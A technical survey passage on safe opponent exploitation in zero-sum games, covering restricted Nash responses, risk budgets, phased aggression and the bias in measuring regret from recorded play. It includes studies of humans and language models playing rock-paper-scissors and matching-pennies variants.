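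No strategy for matching pennies improves on this. Suppose the missed opportunity is at most 1 − λ. If the player correctly believes that the opponent always plays tails, the best response earns 1, so the player must earn at least λ. If the player holds the same belief but the opponent always plays heads, the same probabilities earn at most −λ, while the best response again earns 1. The risk is therefore at least 1 + λ.

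Li and colleagues show that this kind of mixing gives the same two limits in every game with value 0 and payoffs between −1 and 1. They also extend the trade-off to games with a changing state, including a simulation in which a defender protects a park's elephants from six types of poacher.

### Solving the trade as a game

In rock-paper-scissors, a *restricted Nash response* limits risk more efficiently than mixing a best response into safe play. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced the method in 2007. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the player's model of it with probability p and may play anything otherwise. In effect, p is the player's confidence in the model.

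For a model with odds of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the solution is one of three strategies:

| Confidence p | Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff per round if the model is right | Worst case per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.83 to 0.95 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.067 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.95 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | −1 |

The middle strategy drops scissors, which does worst against the model, but keeps rock, which beats the scissors an opponent would play to exploit paper. Simple mixing with w = 1/3 has the same worst case but earns only 0.033, half as much.

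The same idea improves on simple mixing, which has a missed opportunity of 1 − λ and a risk of 1 + λ. In rock-paper-scissors with λ = 2/3, these are 1/3 and 5/3. If the player instead uses the best response to its belief two thirds of the time and the move that this response beats one third of the time, the missed opportunity is still 1/3 but the risk falls to 4/3. Li and colleagues prove that simple mixing can't be improved in some other games, such as matching pennies.

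*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that, for some values of p, restricted Nash responses have been much less exploitable than a full best response while earning only slightly less against the modelled opponent.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All of these strategies can lose in every round if the model is wrong. McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the safe value, and they vary ε during the match. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, tie the amount at risk to the opponent's past errors. In its simplest form, the method needs a player who knows the matrix and sees the opponent's moves. The player keeps a budget k, which starts at 0, and does the following in each round:

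1. Consider only mixtures whose expected payoff is at least v − k against every move, and play the one that does best against the model of the opponent.
2. After the opponent plays b, add u(p,b) − v to the budget, where p is the mixture just played.

The budget can't fall below 0, because no move can reduce it by more than k. After T rounds, the budget equals the player's expected total payoff minus T·v, so that payoff is at least T·v whatever the opponent does.

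The budget can rise from 0 only if the opponent makes a mistake that lets the safe mixture earn more than the value of the game, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. While the budget is above 0, it also grows whenever a riskier mixture earns more than that value against the opponent's move. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses to the other three. If the opponent plays it against the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, the budget rises to 1, and the player can play paper for certain in the next round. If the opponent then plays scissors, the budget returns to 0 and the player goes back to the safe mixture. If the opponent plays rock instead, the budget rises to 2.

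It matters that the budget counts expected payoffs rather than actual winnings. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who risks actual winnings might mix equally in round 1 and, after a win, play paper for certain in round 2 against an opponent who expects this. The loss in round 2 then cancels the win, while a loss in round 1 is not recovered on average, so the player's expected total is −1/3.

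Safe exploitation does not guarantee sublinear regret against the best response. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, meaning opponent mistakes that add to the player's risk budget, because every move earns exactly 0 against the equal mixture. The budget stays at 0, so the player keeps mixing equally. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the player earns 0 on average, while always playing paper would earn T over T rounds.

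In large games such as no-limit Texas hold'em, even the safe strategy is only approximately known. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore measure safety against the worst-case payoff of the player's approximate strategy instead of the value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the player more exploitable than before.

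*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a statistical approach. The player keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's real one with high probability, so the player's expected payoff also stays above the game's value with high probability. Against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, a player using Hoeffding's inequality must observe about 600 moves to be 95 percent sure that paper earns more than 0, and by then has passed up an expected 60 points. The guarantee also fails if the opponent was only pretending to favour rock.

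### Staking a little, then doubling

If the player accepts a small fixed loss over the whole match, it can have a regret bound too. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, prove this for a player who knows a safe mixture but sees only its own payoffs. Count a win as a cost of 0, a tie as ½ and a loss as 1, so that one unit of cost is two points of net payoff. Let d be the smallest probability in the safe mixture, which is 1/3 in rock-paper-scissors, and let

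R = √(2T ln n)/d,

rounded up to a power of two. For 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, R is 512. The player does the following:

1. Start by following a learning algorithm, a relative of Exp3, with probability 1/R and the safe mixture otherwise.
2. After each round, estimate the cost of every action as in Exp3, dividing the observed cost by the probability of the action played.
3. If the estimated total cost of some action since the phase began is more than 2R below that of the safe mixture, double the learner's weight, restart the learner and begin a new phase.
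4. When the weight reaches 1, follow the learner alone for the rest of the match.

Even-Dar and colleagues designed this scheme in 2008, under the name Phased Aggression, for players with full feedback.

### Why the phases cancel

Within a phase, the learner's estimated loss is at most R above that of any fixed strategy, including the safe mixture. If the learner has weight α, the player therefore does at most αR worse than the safe mixture.

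A phase ends only when some action has beaten the safe mixture by more than 2R. The learner is within R of that action, so it has beaten the safe mixture by more than R, and the player has gained at least αR. With R = 512, the phases look like this:

| Phase | Learner's weight | Most the player can lose to the safe mixture | Least it has gained if the phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/512 | 1 | 1 |
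| 2 | 1/256 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/128 | 4 | 4 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 1/2 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 1 | 512 | (lasts to the end) |

If the match stops during phase 3, the player has gained at least 1 + 2 = 3 in the earlier phases and lost at most 4 in this one. If it stops in phase 10, the player has gained at least 511 and then lost at most 512. Either way, the player's expected cost is at most 1 above that of the safe mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the player's expected net payoff is never below −2, however long the match. Luck can still move the result of a single 1,000-round match by about 26 points.

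Until the last phase, the safe mixture also limits the estimates. It has at least half the weight, so the player chooses every action with probability at least d/2 and no estimate exceeds 2/d. This keeps the learner's regret within R in each of these phases, not just on average. In the last phase the estimates have no such limit, but the player then needs only the ordinary bound on Exp3's expected regret, which is below R.

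The regret against the best fixed strategy grows by at most 2R + 2 in each phase, because a phase ends once the safe mixture falls too far behind. There are about log₂ R phases, so the total regret is of order √T/d, up to logarithmic factors.

### How long the player has to wait

The algorithm's constants make it slow to exploit any opponent. Suppose the opponent always plays rock. The safe mixture has a loss of ½ per round and paper has a loss of 0, so with R = 512 each phase lasts about 2,050 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the player is in the fifth phase, with a weight of 1/32 on the learner, and has won only about 60 points. In a match of a million rounds, the learner takes over after about 430,000 rounds, and the player wins about 590,000 points. Against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, the regret bound guarantees a profit only after about 9.5 million rounds.

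Seeing the opponent's moves and knowing the matrix helps a great deal, because the player can then compute the loss of every action. It needs no estimates, and R no longer contains 1/d. For 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, R is 128, and the same scheme with Hedge as the learner wins about 6,700 points from the opponent who always plays rock.

Without that information, some dependence on d is unavoidable. Müller and colleagues consider two actions, the second of which has probability d in the safe mixture. The first always has loss ½, and the second has an average loss that is higher or lower by an amount of order 1/√(dT). If it is higher, a player who wants to keep its expected loss relative to the safe mixture below a constant can't play the second action much more often than the safe mixture does, which is in about dT rounds. That is too few to detect so small a difference, so the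 player also plays the second action too rarely when it is better, and its regret is then of order √(T/d).

A gap of about 1/√d remains between this lower bound and the guarantee. Müller and colleagues close this gap, up to logarithmic factors, when the costs are drawn from a fixed distribution. The player starts with the safe mixture and keeps a confidence interval for each action's average cost. In each round, the player moves to the mixture with the best guaranteed improvement on the current one. As long as the intervals contain the true averages, the mixture never gets worse.

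The guarantee fails if d is 0. Lattimore proved in 2015 that when the safe strategy is a single action, a player that sees only its own payoffs and limits its expected loss relative to that action to a constant must have regret proportional to T against some other action. Each trial of another action may add to the loss, so the player can try other actions only a limited number of times and can't notice if one later becomes profitable.

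If a player's safe mixture leaves out some actions, the player can run the algorithm on the actions it includes. The loss is still at most 1, but the player can exploit opponents only with those actions. In the earlier game of betting and passing, the only safe strategy is to always pass, so this player never bets, even against an opponent who always plays left.

Like any bound on external regret, this one does not account for the opponent's reactions. An opponent that reacts may switch to safe play as soon as the player starts to exploit it. It is still an open question how much a player can win from such opponents in zero-sum games while keeping its expected loss constant.

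### Phased aggression in Kuhn poker

Müller and colleagues extend the algorithm to games with several moves and hidden cards. They test it on Kuhn poker, where two players each put in a dollar and receive one of three cards, a jack, a queen or a king. The safe strategy never uses some actions, so the player drops them, which gives d = 1/3 for the rest.

In matches of 1,000 hands, averaged over five runs, neither the safe strategy nor the phased algorithm lost money to the other methods, and both won money from an ordinary learner related to Exp3. Against an opponent who always bluffs with a jack, the safe strategy won nothing. The ordinary learner lost money at first, then began to win. The phased algorithm broke even until its weight on the learner was large enough, then won at nearly the best possible rate.

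The phased algorithm's caution sometimes reduced its winnings. Against an opponent who raised or called only with a king, the ordinary learner started winning immediately, and the phased algorithm started later. When the opponent played uniformly at random in half of the hands, the ordinary learner eventually overtook the phased algorithm, which could not use the actions it had dropped. But when the opponent played randomly in only 5 percent of hands, the ordinary learner lost throughout, while the phased algorithm won steadily.

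### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, return to restricted responses and limit the loss in each hand. Their program, CS-RNR, starts with an equilibrium strategy and follows these steps at a few fixed points in the match:

1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations, and compute confidence intervals that remain valid however often the program checks them.
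2. Treat a habit as real only if its interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of any false alarm in the whole match is at most 5 percent.
3. Build a model of the opponent that departs from equilibrium by the smallest amount the intervals allow.
4. Solve for the restricted response at some p between 0 and 0.9.
5. Calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that response. Play it only if the answer is within a budget, here 0.15 chips per hand. Otherwise try a lower p.

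A wrong model can reduce the player's winnings but can't push the player's expected loss above the budget, because the last step accounts for every possible opponent. The exception is that small errors in calculating the game's value can put the loss slightly over the budget.

They tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, against 24 scripted opponents over 800 hands. The table shows the average gain per hand over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match, and the highest exploitability of any strategy the method used:

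| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Best response to the model, but only after small trials have proved profitable | 0.034 | not calculated |

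The second and fourth methods model the opponent in the same way and use the same p, but simple mixing is 14 times as exploitable. The fixed restricted response did nearly as well as CS-RNR, but it lacks the check, so its safety depends on a good choice of p. In a smaller test, p = 0.7 raised the exploitability to 0.248.

Li and Huang also tried opponents who knew the program's current strategy. One opponent first played badly to lure the program into exploiting it, then switched to the best response. CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand to it, and the same program without a budget lost 1.25. In 36,000 such hands across three games, the expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than the allowance for solver error.

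The budget applies to each hand, so the guaranteed limit on total loss grows with T and reaches 120 chips over 800 hands, while the limit for phased aggression is constant. CS-RNR also requires solving the whole game, which rules out full-size poker for now.

Detecting habits is slow when the opponent deviates a little everywhere. In a test against 12 such opponents, the program found something to exploit in 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. Rare mistakes are also hard to find, even when they are large. In a ten-card version of Leduc, three opponents blundered only in a situation that seldom came up. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each of them, but after 800 hands CS-RNR had too few examples and was still playing the equilibrium strategy.

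## Measuring the gap to the best response from recorded play

In the poker tests, the experimenters had written the opponents' scripts, so they could calculate the best response exactly. Usually an analyst has only a list of the moves both sides made. The analyst can estimate the shortfall by finding the reply that would have earned the most against those moves and subtracting what the player earned, but this estimate is biased because the analyst uses the same moves to choose the reply and to score it.

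### A gain that isn't there

Every strategy earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors uniformly at random, but the best single action in hindsight gains about 27 points over 1,000 rounds, as calculated in an earlier section. The gain is positive because the analyst picks the largest of the three actions' totals, and at least one total is nearly always positive. Each action pays 1, 0 or −1 with equal probability in each round, so its payoff has a variance of 2/3 and its total after T rounds has a standard deviation of √(2T/3), or about 26 after 1,000 rounds.

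The average of the largest total follows from the variances and covariances. In any round, two actions pay 1 and −1 in one of the three equally likely cases, and one of them pays 0 in each of the other two, so their covariance is −1/3. If we subtract the average of three independent standard normal numbers from each of them, the results have the same variance, 2/3, and covariance, −1/3. For large T, the three totals therefore behave like these results multiplied by √T. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected maximum, which for three standard normal numbers is 3/(2√π), or 0.846. The best single action in hindsight therefore gains about 0.846√T on average, which gives the 27.

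The bias grows if the analyst may choose a different reply for each situation, such as each possible previous move of the opponent. With k equally common situations, each has T/k rounds and contributes 0.846√(T/k), for a total of 0.846√(kT):

| Situations with their own reply | Apparent gain, 300 rounds | Apparent gain, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 27 |
| 3 (the opponent's last move) | 25 | 46 |
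| 9 (both players' last moves) | 44 | 80 |
| 27 (the last three moves of one player) | 76 | 139 |

### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

The remedy is to choose the reply using half of the rounds and score it on the other half. The chosen reply then earns 0 on average against the random opponent, because the choice did not depend on the moves used for scoring.

If the opponent has fixed odds, the two estimates err in opposite directions. Per round, the hindsight total averages at least V because it benefits from luck, and the split estimate averages at most V because the analyst sometimes picks the wrong reply. Over 1,000 rounds against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, the analyst picks rock instead of paper about 5 percent of the time, and the split estimate averages 0.095 per round. Hindsight overstates the true figure of 0.1 by less than 0.001, though its error is largest when there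 is little or nothing to gain.

Splitting makes the estimate less precise. With 500 rounds to score, the standard error is about 0.04 per round. A 300-round match leaves only 150 rounds to score, which raises the standard error to about 0.07 and makes a true edge of 0.1 hard to distinguish from zero. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision.

The halves also have to be independent. Suppose an opponent picks a move at random, repeats it for 50 rounds and then picks again. No single action earns anything on average, but over 1,000 rounds the best action in hindsight gains about 190 points. If the analyst assigns rounds to the halves at random, both halves contain parts of the same 20 streaks, so the action chosen on one half earns nearly 0.19 per round on the other. Choosing the action on the first 500 rounds and scoring it on the last 500 removes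 this bias.

### How the opponent would have answered other moves

Splitting the data cannot show what a reacting opponent would have done if the player had moved differently. If the opponent looks back only m rounds, the analyst can search the record for places where the player happened to make the m moves of interest. A player who mixes equally among three moves produces any given string of four about 12 times in 1,000 rounds, but any given string of six only once or twice. If the player opens wrongly against the password opponent, the record looks just like that of a match against a random player.

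An experimenter who has the opponent's program can run it against new players. *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) describes an experiment with bots that searched for patterns in people's moves and played to beat the predicted next one. One bot tracked how each person tended to move relative to the bot's last move, and 22 of 26 people finished ahead of it. To find out how, Brockbank ran this bot against 1,000 simulated players who always shifted the same way from their own last move, for example from rock to paper to scissors. About 36 percent of them gained roughly 0.2 points per round, about 10 percent lost every round, and nearly all the others broke even. This strategy loses slightly on average, so people could gain from it only by dropping it when it failed. The original match records could not have shown this, because the bot's predictions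 depend on the player it faces.

### People against bots with fixed habits

In Brockbank's other experiment, the bots did not adapt. He and Edward Vul published both experiments as *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024). The analysis covers 217 students, who each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots. They knew the rules, but all they knew about their opponent was that it would stay the same. Each bot followed its habit 90 percent of the time and made each of the other two moves 5 percent of the time.

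Since the experimenters set the habits, V is known and hindsight plays no part. Someone who knows the habit wins 90 percent of rounds and loses 5 percent, for a net payoff of about 254 over the match. The table compares the students with this player. The third column gives the share of the extra wins they took, counting from the one third of rounds that random play wins:

| What the bot's next move depends on | Students' win rate | Share of the available gain | Shortfall in net payoff |
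|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier move, its own or the student's (four bots) | 59.1–66.5% | 45–59% | 55 to 200 |
| Its own last move and the last result (two bots) | 39.7% and 41.3% | 11% and 14% | 130 to 316 |
| The same, plus its own previous shift (one bot) | 34.1% | 1% | 152 to 350 |

The last column gives ranges because win rates don't determine the number of ties. The low figure applies if the students tied every round they didn't win, and the high figure applies if they lost all of those rounds.

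The students soon found the habits that depended on one earlier move. They didn't begin to beat the two bots that reacted to results until the last 100 rounds, and even then they beat them reliably only after ties. They never did better than chance against the most complex bot.

Lack of data does not explain this failure. The most complex bot has nine situations, and each comes up about 33 times in a match. A player who knew which situations mattered and always played to beat the bot's most frequent shift in the current situation would fall only about 11 points short of V.

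Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, used a program built on the language model GPT-4o to look for the source of the difficulty. The program proposes hypotheses about the opponent in words and tests them against the opponent's moves. It succeeded and failed against mostly the same bots as the students. Given a description of each bot's habit, it won more than 80 percent of rounds against six of the seven. Most of the program's shortfall therefore came from failing to propose the right pattern. The same may be true of people, but the experiment didn't test them.

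Matches between two people are harder to assess because nobody knows either player's rule. In *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021), pairs played 300 rounds, and their moves contained complex patterns that their opponents failed to exploit. With 27 situations, even a random player would seem to offer 76 points over 300 rounds, so an analyst has to compare the apparent gain from exploiting a pattern with 76 points, not 0. A player might also have changed the pattern once the opponent began to exploit it.

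### Language models as players and as opponents

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four language models from 2025 play the same bots in 20 matches of 300 rounds per model and bot. Against the seven bots with fixed habits, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people but less often than a player who knew the habit, and they approached that player's win rate sooner than people did. A smaller model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the match went on. None of the four models could exploit the most complex bot.

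The researchers then searched for short programs that predict each player's moves. The program that fitted people's moves tracked only how often the opponent made each move, while those for the three stronger models also used earlier moves. The researchers treat these programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, which the fit supports but doesn't prove.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, studied the reverse question of how much an opponent could gain from a language model. The game is a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, in which the row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch. Every prize is u or 2u, except that the row player gets ku when the choices are top and left, where k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium the row player chooses top half the time whatever k is, because that probability only has to keep the column player indifferent.

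When k was 8, all six models chose top in at least 95 percent of their replies. A column player who knows this would play the right column and earn at least about 1.95u, compared with 1.5u in equilibrium.

Combining different prompts can hide such a weakness. When k was 2, Gemma 4 as row player chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the model played top exactly half the time overall, as in equilibrium. An opponent who knew the order in each prompt could still have won every time.

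Foster therefore estimated the opponent's gain separately for each version of the prompt. He randomly split the model's replies to that prompt into two halves, chose the opponent's best response on one half and scored it on the other. A random split is safe here because every reply came from a fresh conversation. The table gives the gains as percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prompts, with 95 percent margins of error after the ± signs. In the runs with a randomiser, the model could request random numbers between 0 and 1 and decide how to use them.

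| Model | Gain without randomiser | Gain with randomiser | Bounds for an opponent who knows the odds, with randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 ± 1.3 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 0 to 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 ± 2.8 | 11.1 ± 2.2 | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 ± 2.8 | 13.7 ± 3.6 | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 ± 5.7 | −1.5 ± 5.8 | 0 to 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 ± 5.7 | 3.7 ± 5.6 | 0 to 18.5 |
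| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 6.6 ± 2.6 | 0 to 15.5 |

The randomiser reduced the gain for every model, but four of the six remained measurably exploitable. Gemma 4 requested a number in only 7 percent of its decisions when k was 4 or 8. For Haiku and Luna, the measured gain is statistically indistinguishable from 0, but the data don't rule out a gain of 14 or 18 percent (last column) for an opponent who knew the model's odds. Foster collected only 10 replies per prompt version from the three commercial models (the last three in the table), compared with 40 from the others, so the opponent's choice was based on only five replies.

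Foster states that he defined these analyses after reading the replies. Splitting the data does not remove this further form of hindsight, because he had already seen both halves when he chose the measure. The gains without the randomiser are probably too large to come from this choice. The smaller gains with the randomiser would be more convincing if the same analysis, fixed in advance, gave similar results on new replies.

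### When a bound is too loose to help

In 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, no player's net payoff can fall more than 600 short of the benchmark, so a regret bound above 600 carries no information. A bound above V is also of little use, because it guarantees less than blind mixing does. These are the guarantees from earlier sections at T = 300:

| Method | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Counting the replies of an opponent who best-responds 90% of the time | 3.2 |
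| Hedge with the three actions | 26 |
| Hedge with 81 plans | 51 |
| Hedge with 19,764 plans | 77 |
| Exp3 with the three actions | 165 |
| UCB1 with the three actions | about 2,050 |

Against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, V is only 30 over 300 rounds, so even Hedge with the three actions guarantees a profit of only about 4 points.

A player can gain much more against the bots, and the bounds are useful there. To exploit a habit that depends on one earlier move, or on the last result, a plan chooses one of three replies in each of three situations, so there are 27 plans for each kind of dependence. The bot's last move, the player's last move and the last result together give 81 plans. The most complex bot has nine situations, which add 3⁹ = 19,683. The right plan earns 0.85 per round on average after any history, so Hedge's regret against that plan is also Hedge's shortfall from V, even though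 some of the bots react to the player.

On average, the students fell short of the best response by more than Hedge's guarantee allows, whichever type of bot they faced. The gap was at least 55 for bots with the simplest habits (Hedge's bound is 51), at least 130 for bots whose habits depend on results (51), and at least 152 for bots with the most complex habits (77). The comparison favours Hedge because its list contains the right plan from the start, while the students had to think of it.

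One of the four simplest bots usually plays the move that beats the student's last move. A player who knows this tendency, but not the payoffs or the results, falls at most 3.2 points short of V. The students knew the payoffs but were not told about the tendency, and they fell at least 55 points short.

In Foster's game, the bounds are too loose for so few replies. Hedge's regret bound over T rounds with n actions is w√(T ln n / 2), where w is the range of the payoffs. If an opponent with two actions ran Hedge for 40 rounds against each version of a prompt, the bound per round, averaged over both roles and the three values of k, would be about 13 percent of the equilibrium payoff. For 10 rounds, it would be about 25 percent.

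Without the randomiser, the gains available from the three models with 40 replies are well above 13 percent, so Hedge guarantees the opponent a profit. With the randomiser, the measured gains from these models are between 3.9 and 13.7 percent, and Hedge guarantees almost nothing beyond the equilibrium payoff, which the opponent could secure by mixing. Yet an opponent who picked the best reply to 20 earlier answers did earn those gains.
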